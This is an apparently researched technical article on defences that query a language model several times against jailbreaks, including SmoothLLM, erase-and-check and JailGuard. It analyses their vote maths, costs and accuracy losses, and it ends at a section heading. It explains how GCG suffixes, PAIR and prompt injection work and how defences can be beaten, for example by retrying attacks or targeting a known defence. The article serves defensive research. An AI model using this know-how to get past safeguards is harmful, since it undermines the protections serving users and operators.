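# The cost of defences that query a model several times and combine the results

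## How a defence that queries a model several times works

A multi-query defence protects a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. It runs a model on several altered versions of a request and combines the results, usually to decide whether the request is an attack. At least four research groups published such defences between September and December 2023, and new variants were still appearing in 2026. They work well against some attacks and poorly against others. The extra computation affects every user because the defence has to run on harmless requests too.

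### Attacks, and why some of them break easily

An adversarial input is one designed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong or unwanted output. For a language model, the input is a piece of text called the prompt. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term adversarial prompt attack for any manipulation of the prompt that makes the output serve the attacker's aims. One common form is prompt injection, in which the attacker places an instruction inside material that the model is processing for somebody else, such as a CV or an email. Another is the jailbreak, an input written to make a chat model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

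Some jailbreaks are fluent prose in which the attacker wraps the request in a story or assigns the model a character without scruples. Others come from a computer search. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a harmful request and looks for a suffix, a string of characters to append to it, that makes the model comply. The suffix usually reads as gibberish. Finding one takes roughly 256,000 queries to the model at GCG's default settings, according to *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The usual measure of an attack's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful response. On the blog DebugML, the SmoothLLM researchers give GCG a rate of 98% against Vicuna, a small open chat model of 2023, and 28.7% against GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

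Robey and colleagues then randomly changed between 5 and 20% of the characters in the suffixes and tried the attacks again on Vicuna and on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The attack success rate at least halved at nearly every level of damage, and it often fell by more than a factor of ten. This is probably because the search fits the suffix to the model character by character, so a few wrong characters spoil the fit. Ordinary requests tolerate errors better. Most readers and most language models can work out what "How lonq shou1d I boil an egg?" means. So if a defender sends the model several slightly damaged versions of a request, an optimised attack should fail on most of them, while a harmless request should mostly still work.

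Which kinds of attack a small change to the input can undo is disputed. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) claims that it can undo attacks in general, including role-play templates and doctored images, because they all depend on elaborate construction. The claim looks weak for fluent text, since misspelling some words in a role-play prompt leaves the scenario intact. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six published defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, and found no consistent protection. The case for repeated queries is therefore strongest against machine-optimised attack strings.

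### The SmoothLLM procedure

SmoothLLM is the easiest of these defences to follow, and several later designs keep its outline but replace one part. The defender first chooses the number of copies, N, and the perturbation rate, q. Each copy is an altered version of the user's request, sent to the model as a separate query. The perturbation rate is the share of the request's characters that the defence randomly changes in each copy. Robey and colleagues mostly used values of q from 5 to 20% and N no higher than 20.

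1. The defence makes N copies of the prompt.
2. It changes q per cent of the characters in each copy, independently of the other copies. An *insert* adds a random character after each selected character. A *swap* replaces each selected character with a random one (despite the name, no two characters trade places). A *patch* overwrites one unbroken run of characters whose length is q per cent of the prompt.
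3. The model answers every copy, which gives N responses.
4. A judge, meaning a program or model that labels a response as harmful or harmless, labels each of them.
5. An aggregation rule turns the N labels into one decision. In SmoothLLM the rule is a majority vote: the verdict is "harmful" if more than half of the responses carry that label. An exact tie counts as harmless.
6. The defence picks at random one of the responses whose label agrees with the verdict, and the user receives that response as it stands.

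The alterations cover the whole prompt because the defender does not know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. The defence needs several copies because the random changes in any single copy may miss the sensitive part of an attack string, or may hit the one word on which a harmless question depends. How quickly the defence becomes more reliable as N grows depends on an assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates the original version of this assumption, which is that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix differ, for some fixed k.

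With N = 5, q = 10% and swaps, the defence makes five copies of the request "How long should I boil an egg?" and replaces three random characters in each, because the request has 30 characters. One copy might read "How lonq sho#ld I boil an eg4?", another "H0w long should I bo!l anTegg?" and a third "How long shou1d I boil an e&K?". Suppose the model answers four of the copies with a cooking time but responds to the third, where "egg" has become "e&K", by asking what the user would like to boil. The judge finds all five responses harmless, so the verdict is "harmless" and the defence returns one of the five at random. The user has four chances in five of getting a cooking time and one in five of being asked what they would like to boil, even though the original request was clear.

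Now suppose the prompt is "[harmful request] [attack string]". The attacked prompts that Robey and colleagues generated for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. For a prompt of this length, the swap at q = 10% picks 16 characters, and on average about nine of these fall inside the attack string. If this breaks the attack in four of the five copies, the model refuses those four and complies with the fifth. One harmful response out of five is less than half, so the verdict is "harmless" and the user receives one of the four refusals.

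If the string had survived in three copies, the verdict would have been "harmful", and step 6 would have returned one of the three harmful responses to the attacker. The basic procedure protects only by outvoting harmful responses and never blocks a request. This is easy to miss when SmoothLLM is described as a way of detecting attacks.

### What the judge labels, and what the user gets back

Whether a response counts as "harmful" in step 4 depends on the judge. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes two common kinds. A keyword judge searches the response for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts any response without one as a successful jailbreak. The other kind is a separate language model, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which Ji and colleagues ask whether the response refuses the question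 or answers it.

A keyword judge cannot distinguish harmful answers from helpful ones. It would label all five egg responses as jailbreaks, but the user would still get one of the five, so the mistake makes no difference here. It matters more when a response is neither an answer nor a refusal. Robey and colleagues noticed that when the perturbation rate q was high, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak, which explains why, with four copies or fewer, a perturbation rate of 20% sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than a lower rate did.

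A defence can also mistake a harmless request for an attack. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) describes a defence that randomly drops parts of the request and looks for refusals among the responses. When a dropped part carries key information, the model sometimes responds that it is unable to answer, in words close to those of a safety refusal. Enough of these responses can lead the defence to flag the request.

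Step 6 also has variants. Once the vote has cleared a request, there is little sense in answering a misspelt copy of it. The system in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, by Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), therefore answers the original request when more than half of the responses accept, and otherwise returns a randomly chosen refusal. Robey and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, raising the threshold for a "harmful" verdict from one half to (N − 1)/N. A single harmless response is then enough for a "harmless" verdict, after which the model answers the unaltered prompt. They report about the same protection against GCG and against PAIR, a fluent attack that another language model writes. Taken literally, though, this rule looks risky, because an attack that fails on most of its copies would also get a "harmless" verdict and reach the model intact.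 The rule of Lin and colleagues avoids this problem because it returns a refusal when the model refuses most copies.

### Deleting, rephrasing and comparing

Other designs differ in how they alter the request and in what they do with the results. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes text instead of scrambling it as SmoothLLM does. It deletes tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model processes text. Its repeated queries go to a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe, rather than to the main model.

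The defender sets a maximum number of deletions, d. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. The defence labels the prompt harmful as soon as the filter flags any version, and safe only if it passes them all. Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token attack string to the end of a harmful request. If d is at least 20, one of the shortened versions is the harmful request alone, so a filter that flags the request by itself will also catch the attacked prompt, whatever the string contains.

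Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to detect at least as large a share of harmful prompts with an added suffix of up to d tokens as the filter detects without any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured this guaranteed minimum at 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, on the 520 harmful requests of the AdvBench test set. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 of those requests. For attack strings in the middle of the prompt, an *insertion* mode deletes every possible run of up to d tokens, and for scattered attack tokens an *infusion* mode deletes every possible subset, so the number of checks rises steeply. The guarantee does not cover a fluent attack with no separable block of text, because no deletion then leaves a plain harmful request.

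Unlike a majority vote, a rule that rejects a request after one flag becomes more likely to reject harmless requests as checks are added, because a single stray "harmful" label is enough. Truncation can also make an innocent request look alarming. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a" when the last two words are removed. Because the procedure stops at the first flag, a harmless request that passes goes through every check, while an attack may be stopped after fewer.

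SemanticSmooth, by Ji and colleagues, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but makes the copies by having a language model rewrite the request. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting the spelling, putting the verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. Different rewrites work against different attacks. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish suffix but leaves a fluent attack almost untouched, whereas a summary can remove the fictional setting on which a fluent attack relies. The lightest rewrites work best for harmless requests, so Ji and colleagues train a small additional network to choose rewrites for each input. The rewriting also requires model calls before the copies are answered.

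Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their system scrambles characters or words, repairs each copy with one of the seven rewrites, then queries the model and takes the vote. They argue that responses to scrambled text are hard to predict because such text is unlike anything in the model's training data, and that repair brings the copies back to ordinary language.

JailGuard, the system of Zhang and colleagues, drops the question of harm altogether and looks for disagreement. It creates N variants of the input, collects the N responses, and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From there the calculation has three steps:

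- For every pair of responses i and j, it computes the cosine similarity S(i, j) of their vectors.
- It divides each response's similarities by their total, so that they sum to one. The result is a profile Q(i) of how response i relates to all N responses.
- It compares every two profiles with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions: D(i, j) is the sum over k of Q(i, k) × log[Q(i, k) / Q(j, k)].

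JailGuard treats the input as an attack if any D(i, j) reaches a threshold, which was 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5. It also treats the input as an attack if the model refuses every variant, even though the divergence between the refusals is low.

This approach can catch attacks whose responses contain nothing a harm judge would flag. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a language model has to say whether a message is spam, and the attacker has added text that makes it reply "Not spam". The reply contains neither harmful content nor a refusal. When the input is slightly altered, however, the injected instruction tends to fail in some variants, so the responses differ. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 11,000 items, covering 15 kinds of attack, around GPT-3.5 and the image-reading model MiniGPT-4. On this dataset, JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs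 correctly.

The egg request shows how one odd reply can get a harmless request flagged. Suppose that the four cooking times are identical in meaning (similarity 1) and that the puzzled fifth reply has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The divergence between the fifth profile and any of the others is then 0.13 in one direction and 0.17 in the other, several times the threshold. A single such pair is enough to flag the request, whereas a majority vote would have ignored the odd reply. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports this kind of failure with JailGuard on Qwen, a model that accepts images as well as text. Qwen's answers about harmless images varied when the images were rotated, and JailGuard flagged them. The paper also describes the reverse failure, in which the model complied with every variant of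 an attack, so there was no disagreement to detect.

### Three meanings of "aggregation"

All the rules so far decide whether a request is an attack or whether the model should accept it. The user then receives either one whole response or a fresh answer to the original prompt. When the vote is wrong, the defence refuses a harmless request or lets an attack through. Answer quality suffers mainly when the user receives a response to a damaged copy of the prompt.

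Voting on the answer itself is older and comes from image recognition. In randomized smoothing, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the defence adds random noise to many copies of an image, a classifier names the object in each, and the defence returns the most frequent name. Self-denoised smoothing, one of the defences in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, originally did the same for text. It hides some of the words, has the model fill the gaps, classifies the result (as a favourable or unfavourable film review, for instance) and takes the majority label. Such a scheme need not refuse any request, but it can return a wrong label because an alteration can change the question. If a random character turns "15% of 80" into "75% of 80", the model may give a correct answer to the wrong sum, and enough such copies will outvote the right answer. The method also needs answers that a program can match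 with one another, whereas five answers to a request for a film recommendation may all differ without any being wrong.

Merging text means writing a new response from several others, for example by giving all N responses to a model and asking it to combine them. SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and JailGuard do not do this. Merging requires generating another long text, can blend contradictory statements, and can carry a harmful passage from one response into the final text even if the other responses were refusals. We can therefore infer little about a defence that merges from measurements of one that votes, although both "aggregate outputs".

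Repeated sampling for accuracy resembles all of these defences, but its aim is to get more answers right, for example on mathematics problems, and no attacker is involved. A developer sends the same question to a model many times, lets the randomness in the model's word choice produce different attempts, and keeps the most common final answer. Because the prompt is not altered, any attack string in it stays intact in every sample, and the vote includes no damaged versions that could expose the attack. Accuracy gains from repeated sampling are not evidence that a multi-query defence improves answers, because the defence also alters the question.

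### The four costs

The SmoothLLM researchers point out on DebugML that a defence could trivially stop every jailbreak by returning nothing, or by changing every character of the prompt and returning the model's response. Nobody would use either defence, because a defence has to leave the system useful. Defences that query a model several times can make a system less useful in four ways.

A defence that queries a model several times lowers clean performance, the quality of a system's answers to requests that are not attacks, when the user receives a response to a misspelt, shortened or rephrased copy of their request. It can also raise false alarms by treating harmless requests as attacks. The model's safety training already causes some over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests for any reason, and false alarms add to it.

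The third drawback is more computation. Overhead is the general term for the extra tokens, computing time, memory, energy or money that a defence uses compared with the undefended system. SmoothLLM multiplies the number of queries by N, and judges and rewriting steps add more computation.

The fourth is a longer wait, or latency. An operator with enough hardware can run the N queries side by side, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The system still cannot choose a response until enough queries have finished to settle the vote. An undefended chatbot can show its first words almost at once and write the rest while the user reads, so the delay to the first token and the delay to the complete answer need to be measured separately.

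## What each additional query buys

A single altered copy stops some attacks, so the value of further copies depends on how many more they stop. That number depends mostly on α, the chance that an attack fails on one copy. This chance varies with the attack, the model, the kind of alteration and the perturbation rate q.

### The vote as repeated coin tosses

Suppose that the judge labels every response correctly and that each copy independently has the same α. SmoothLLM then behaves like N tosses of a biased coin, and it stops the attack if the attack fails on at least half of the copies. Robey and colleagues write the probability of this as a binomial sum:

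P(attack stopped) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here t is the number of copies on which the attack fails, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With three copies and α = 0.6, the attack fails on exactly two copies with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and on all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The total is 0.648, barely better than the 0.6 that a single copy achieves. The same sum gives these probabilities of stopping an attack:

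| α | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 11 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The second copy usually gives the largest improvement for the computation it adds. At α = 0.8, one copy lets through 20 attacks in 100 and two copies let through 4. Adding eight more copies lowers the figure to about 0.6, so stopping another three or four attacks takes five times the computation. At α = 0.6, those eight copies give no improvement, and the defence needs at least 12 copies to do better than it did with two.

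### Ties matter more than most extra copies

The attack's success rate goes up and down as the number of copies (N) alternates between odd and even, because SmoothLLM counts a tie as harmless. An attack has to succeed on both copies when N is 2, but on only two of the three when N is 3.

Adding a copy to an even number of copies can therefore never help. If the vote was tied, the new copy may create a harmful majority. If harmful responses already led, they led by at least two, so they keep their majority even if the new response is harmless. A defender who runs 11 copies under this rule would be at least as safe with 10. By the same reasoning, adding a copy to an odd number can never hurt. Both results hold for any α and do not require the copies to be independent.

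At α = 0.6 and N = 10, the vote splits five to five about 20% of the time. If ties counted as harmful, the chance of stopping the attack would drop from 0.83 to 0.63, and at N = 2 it would drop from 0.84 to 0.36. Comparing two defences by their N therefore requires knowing how each one settles a tie.

### When more copies help the attacker

When α is below one half, the attack is expected to succeed on most copies. A larger sample is more likely to show that majority, so the defence gets worse as N grows. At α = 0.4, it stops 37% of attacks with 10 copies and only 10% with 50. Two copies stop 64%, but only because ties are decided in the defence's favour.

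The turning point depends on the threshold for a "harmful" verdict. If the defence gave that verdict only when all N responses were harmful, and otherwise returned one of the harmless ones, it would stop an attack with probability 1 − (1 − α)^N. This is 0.994 for α = 0.4 and N = 10, and every extra copy would increase it. (The figure does not apply to the variant that Robey and colleagues tested, which answers the original prompt.) However, a keyword judge counts only refusals as harmless, so a single stray refusal among otherwise good answers would become the reply to a harmless request.

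### Copies that fail together

The binomial sum assumes that the copies are independent. SmoothLLM comes close to this for a given prompt, since it draws the random changes for each copy separately. But α differs between prompts, so a defender who measures an average α over many attacks and puts it into the formula will usually get the wrong answer.

Suppose that half of all attacks fail on every copy (α = 1), while the other half fail on only one copy in five (α = 0.2). Using the average α of 0.6, the formula gives a success rate of 0.83 with ten copies. The actual rate is about 0.52, because the defence stops all of the attacks in the first group but only about 3% of those in the second. With two copies, the actual rate is higher, at 0.68. As N grows, the rate approaches 0.5, the share of attacks whose own α is above one half.

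Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between the results of two copies, taken over the whole mix of attacks. The share of votes from N correlated copies is only as steady as the share from N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is two thirds, so ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Even when ρ is 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to only 2.7, and adding more can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

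Other designs introduce further correlation between the results. If a language model paraphrases the same request ten times, several of the paraphrases may be nearly identical, and an attack that survives one will probably survive the rest. A judge that misclassifies a certain style of harmful answer will misclassify it in every copy. Using different kinds of alteration, such as a translation, a summary and a spelling correction, should reduce the overlap, although each affects the quality of the answer differently.

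### Attack success in the 2023–24 experiments

Most of the published evidence on N comes from Robey and colleagues, who attacked the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With two copies and q = 10%, they report these success rates for the GCG attack:

| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

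The patch does much worse than swaps because it often misses the attack string. The attacked Vicuna prompts averaged 179 characters, 106 of them in the string. A 17-character patch placed at random in such a prompt leaves the whole string intact about 35% of the time. Swaps scatter the same number of changes over the prompt, so they almost always hit the string. On Vicuna, using swaps instead of patches cut the attack's success by almost two thirds without adding queries.

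With swaps and more than six copies, attack success fell below 1% on both models. This is hard to reconcile with the binomial model. Under the published tie rule, a 13.9% success rate with two copies means that the attack succeeds on about 37% of single copies, since 0.37² is roughly 0.14. Eight copies should then still let through about 13% of attacks. Even if some attack strings are sturdier than others, the rate could not fall below about 11%. The results fit much better if the experiments broke ties at random. An attack that succeeds on 13.9% of single copies would then also succeed against two copies 13.9% of the time, and against eight copies 0.9% of the time. It is unclear whether the experiments did this, but the steep improvement from two copies to eight may come more from how ties were handled than from the extra evidence.

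Robey and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and q = 5% on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of harmful requests. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%, but cut that of PAIR, a fluent attack, only from 82% to 47%. PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and fell further on GPT-3.5, from 76% to 12%.

The Vicuna result has two possible explanations, which differ on how much N matters. If all the PAIR prompts were equally resistant to misspelling, 47% would imply an α of about 0.42, and ten copies would work worse than two. If some prompts were nearly immune to misspelling while others broke easily, N would hardly matter, because the defence would already be stopping the fragile ones. Testing several values of N could distinguish between these explanations. In either case, adding copies at the same q would not have brought PAIR close to GCG's 1%.

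The same comparison included a perplexity filter, which checks the prompt once and rejects it if a language model assigns the text very low probability. Averaged over four models, GCG succeeded 0.5% of the time against the filter and 0.75% of the time against SmoothLLM, so the repeated queries gave no additional protection against gibberish suffixes. They did help against PAIR, which succeeded on average 53% of the time with no defence, 36% with the filter and 21% with SmoothLLM.

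### The guarantee behind SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, for which they calculate α instead of measuring it. They assume that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Then α is the chance that the defence changes at least k characters of the string.

For swaps, calculating α is a counting problem. If the prompt has m characters, s of them in the attack string, and the defence picks M positions at random, the chance that exactly i of those positions fall in the string is C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M). (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) for the first factor, apparently by mistake; *Towards Realistic Guarantees* has the correct term.) Adding up these chances for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction because each replacement is drawn from an alphabet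 of 100 characters and so matches the original one time in a hundred.

For the average attacked Llama 2 prompt used earlier (m = 168, s = 95), q = 10% gives M = 16. If k = 5, α is 0.99 and a single copy is nearly enough. If k = 8, α is 0.78, and the binomial sum gives a 95% chance of stopping the attack with two copies and 99% with ten.

If q is halved to 5%, the defence changes only eight characters. For k = 8, all of them have to land in the attack string, so α falls below 0.01. The defence then stops about 2% of attacks with two copies and practically none with ten. More queries cannot make up for a perturbation rate that is too low for the attack, and raising q does more damage to ordinary requests.

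The weak point is the assumption of a sharp cut-off at k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, first published in November 2025, tested it on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests and both GCG and PAIR. As more characters were changed, attack success fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. It roughly followed the curve a × e^(−bi) + c, where i is the number of changed characters and c is the success rate at which the curve levels off. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted curve was 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value.

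The original assumption looks too optimistic, because it says that no attack survives k changes and some do, although *Towards Realistic Guarantees* calls it overly conservative. The paper's revised assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable, allows an attack to succeed with a probability of at most ε once at least k characters of the string have changed. A cautious lower bound on α is then (1 − ε) times the chance of changing at least k characters. This bound counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a success for the attacker. Setting ε to zero restores the original condition on copies with k or more changes.

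In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants at least a 95% chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changed characters, so k = 6. The paper recommends ten copies for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and q = 10%, but by its own formula two are enough. The defence changes 24 characters in each copy, and at least six of them fall in the attack string 97.8% of the time. The lower bound on α is therefore 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.93, which gives two copies a 99.5% probability of stopping the attack.

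The fitted curve starts at about 31% with no characters changed, which suggests that the average includes many attack strings that never worked on Llama 2. For the strings that did work, the chance of surviving six changes would be closer to 14% than 5%. Two copies would still give about 97%, assuming that all working strings are equally fragile. But ε is an average over many strings, and a minority that survive changes more often would make the calculation wrong in the same way as the correlated copies described above. The guarantee also covers only attacks that resemble those used to fit the curve.

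### Attackers who try again, or know the defence

All these probabilities are for a single attempt. SmoothLLM makes new random changes every time, so an attacker can submit the same prompt repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. In the k = 8 example at q = 10%, about 5% of attempts get through with two copies, giving the attacker an even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. With ten copies, about 1% get through, and the attacker needs roughly 66 tries for the same chance. The additional queries slow the attacker down, and they help more if the service detects and blocks repeated attempts.

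An attacker may also design the prompt with the defence in mind. GCG cannot do this directly because it needs gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. SmoothLLM's random changes and vote have no usable gradient. Robey and colleagues therefore ran GCG against a stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM with ten copies. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This result is weak evidence about attackers who do not need gradients, and PAIR's results had already shown that fluent text survives misspelling fairly well. More recent evaluations, which use attacks built around a known defence, have generally found published defences much weaker than they appeared in their original tests.

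### Why image classifiers need thousands of samples

Ten copies is far fewer than the number used in randomized smoothing, the method on which SmoothLLM is modelled. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a guarantee. On a graphics card of the time, this took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 test image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

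Cohen and colleagues needed so many queries because their guarantee is much stronger than SmoothLLM's. It covers every possible change to the image up to a certain size, called the radius. It is also based on measurements of the individual image, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes a value for k. They calculate the radius as R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower bound on the chance that the classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the standard bell curve.

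The radius grows as p approaches 1, but showing that p is close to 1 takes a great many samples. Even if all n copies receive the same label, one can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For ten copies this bound is 0.501, which is just enough to establish that the label has a majority, so the radius is practically zero. A hundred copies give a bound of 0.933 and a radius of 1.5σ. The radius rises to 2.5σ with a thousand copies, 3.2σ with ten thousand, and 3.8σ with a hundred thousand.

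Producing a label without a guarantee takes far less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and labelled 65% of them correctly. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who can push the vote towards an even split can make it abstain much more often.

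Later work found that a fixed 100,000 samples is usually wasteful. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. That agrees fairly well with the unanimous case above, where cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 10,000 shrinks the radius by 16%, though cutting it to 1,000 shrinks the radius by 35%.

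Other methods choose the number of samples separately for each image. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) roughly estimates p from a small first sample, then calculates how many more samples the image needs to keep the loss of radius within a set limit. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), the user fixes the radius in advance and the sampling proceeds in stages. After each stage, the procedure certifies the image, stops because certification looks unlikely, or draws a much larger sample.

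Each check of the result during sampling is another opportunity to be misled by chance, so a defender who keeps testing until the answer looks good will certify too many images. To prevent this, the staged method divides the permitted error equally among its stages. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which give a range for p after every sample and keep the chance that any of these ranges is wrong below a single limit. One version is based on an imagined gambler who bets against each possible value of p. A value drops out of the range once the gambler has won so much that the value is no longer believable.

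With this betting method, Voráček needed on average 531 to 2,169 samples to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a given radius. The staged method needed 1,976 to 4,623. The savings come from easy images, where p is far from the value the radius requires. Images with p close to that value still need large samples. Even 531 queries would be a lot for a chatbot that has to write a full response to each one.

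## How combining altered copies worsens answers

SmoothLLM returns an answer to an altered copy of the user's request, never to the original. It puts random characters into every request to break any attack string, so harmless questions are altered too.

### A vote on harm ignores whether the answer is right

The question "A box holds 24 eggs. How many eggs are in 15 boxes?" has 51 characters, so swaps at q = 10% change five of them in each copy. All four digits stay the same in about 65% of copies. In the rest, the model receives text such as "2k eggs" or "35 boxes" and may answer a different question.

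Suppose the model is right whenever the digits are intact and wrong otherwise. The judge labels every response harmless, because a wrong number of eggs is not dangerous, and the defence returns one of the responses at random. The user therefore gets the right answer 65% of the time, however many copies the defence makes.

A defence that voted on the number itself would do better, because random damage tends to produce different wrong answers in different copies, while the right answer is always 360. With five copies, 360 has an outright majority 77% of the time, and it is the most common answer about 95% of the time if no two wrong answers match. But this kind of vote works only for sums, labels and multiple-choice questions, not for letters, essays or code.

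A vote on harm removes one kind of bad reply. A keyword judge counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal, so when most copies get a proper answer, the defence discards the apologies but keeps confident answers to the wrong question.

### SmoothLLM's scores on multiple-choice tests

Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on three standard tests in which the model picks from a list of options. PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, OpenBookQA poses elementary science questions with four options, and ToxiGen asks whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. On PIQA, with q = 5%, they report these percentages of correct answers:

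| Model and kind of change | N = 2 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 20 | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, swap | 55.1 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 2, patch | 58.0 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Vicuna, swap | 58.8 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna, patch | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.7 | 71.9 | 77.4 |

Undefended Llama 2 scores 26.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing. With two swapped copies, that margin shrinks to 5.1 points. Using two copies usually gives the most protection for the computation, but it also gives the worst scores on this test. With 20 patched copies, Llama 2 keeps about three quarters of its original margin, but needs ten times as many queries as with two. Lowering q to 2% helps, although the best scores at that rate were still about four points below those without the defence.

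Robey and colleagues found that patches gave higher PIQA scores than swaps for both models and at every N and q they tried. A patch ruins one stretch of text and leaves the rest readable, while swaps at q = 5% put an error into almost a quarter of all five-letter words. Leaving the rest of the text intact also made patches the weakest protection against GCG.

The rise in accuracy with N is puzzling, since a vote on harm should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Robey and colleagues attribute it to a better estimate of the majority vote, which makes sense if the vote was on the option chosen. If Llama 2 picked the right option on 58% of patched copies, and every question were equally hard, voting on the option would give 65% accuracy with six copies, 69% with ten and 76% with 20. The reported scores of 64.4%, 67.0% and 70.3% fall further below these predictions as N grows, as one would expect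 if the model answers some questions wrongly on most of their copies.

The tie rule could also make accuracy rise with the number of copies. If the model sometimes apologises instead of answering a damaged question, an even split between two copies returns the apology, and further copies outvote it. But this effect should add little after six copies, and the scores keep rising up to 20. The PIQA figures therefore probably reflect a vote on the answer, even though Robey and colleagues describe the ordinary algorithm. If so, a chatbot user who asks an open question should expect accuracy closer to the single-copy 58% than to 70%.

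OpenBookQA and ToxiGen cannot support Robey and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothLLM imposes no significant trade-off, although they describe the defended and undefended scores on these two tests as particularly close. Undefended Llama 2 scored 33.8% on OpenBookQA and Vicuna 33.1%, only eight or nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. At q = 5%, the scores fell to between 22.8 and 28.6%, so the defence removed most or all of the models' advantage over guessing. The drop looks small because the undefended scores were already close to chance. Using more copies did not help, which is also what we would expect from a vote on the answer, since voting cannot recover information when each copy's answer is close to a guess.

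On ToxiGen, the undefended models scored 51.6% and 52.9%, which is close to chance, so the test would have shown almost no loss even if a defence had replaced the whole question with noise. PIQA is the only one of the three tests on which the models did well enough for a loss to show, and the loss there was clear. In their 2025 abstract, Robey and colleagues call the trade-off "small, though non-negligible", which is more accurate than the earlier conclusion but still understates the loss at low N.

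The accuracy tables stop at q = 5%, but the two-copy protection figures for GCG used q = 10%. The main attack success rates come from the best of 30 combinations of N and q, with q as high as 20%. On a fourth test, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, performance fell roughly linearly as q rose. A defender who wants the strongest reported protection should therefore expect worse answers than the PIQA table suggests.

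### Larger losses on exact instructions and arithmetic

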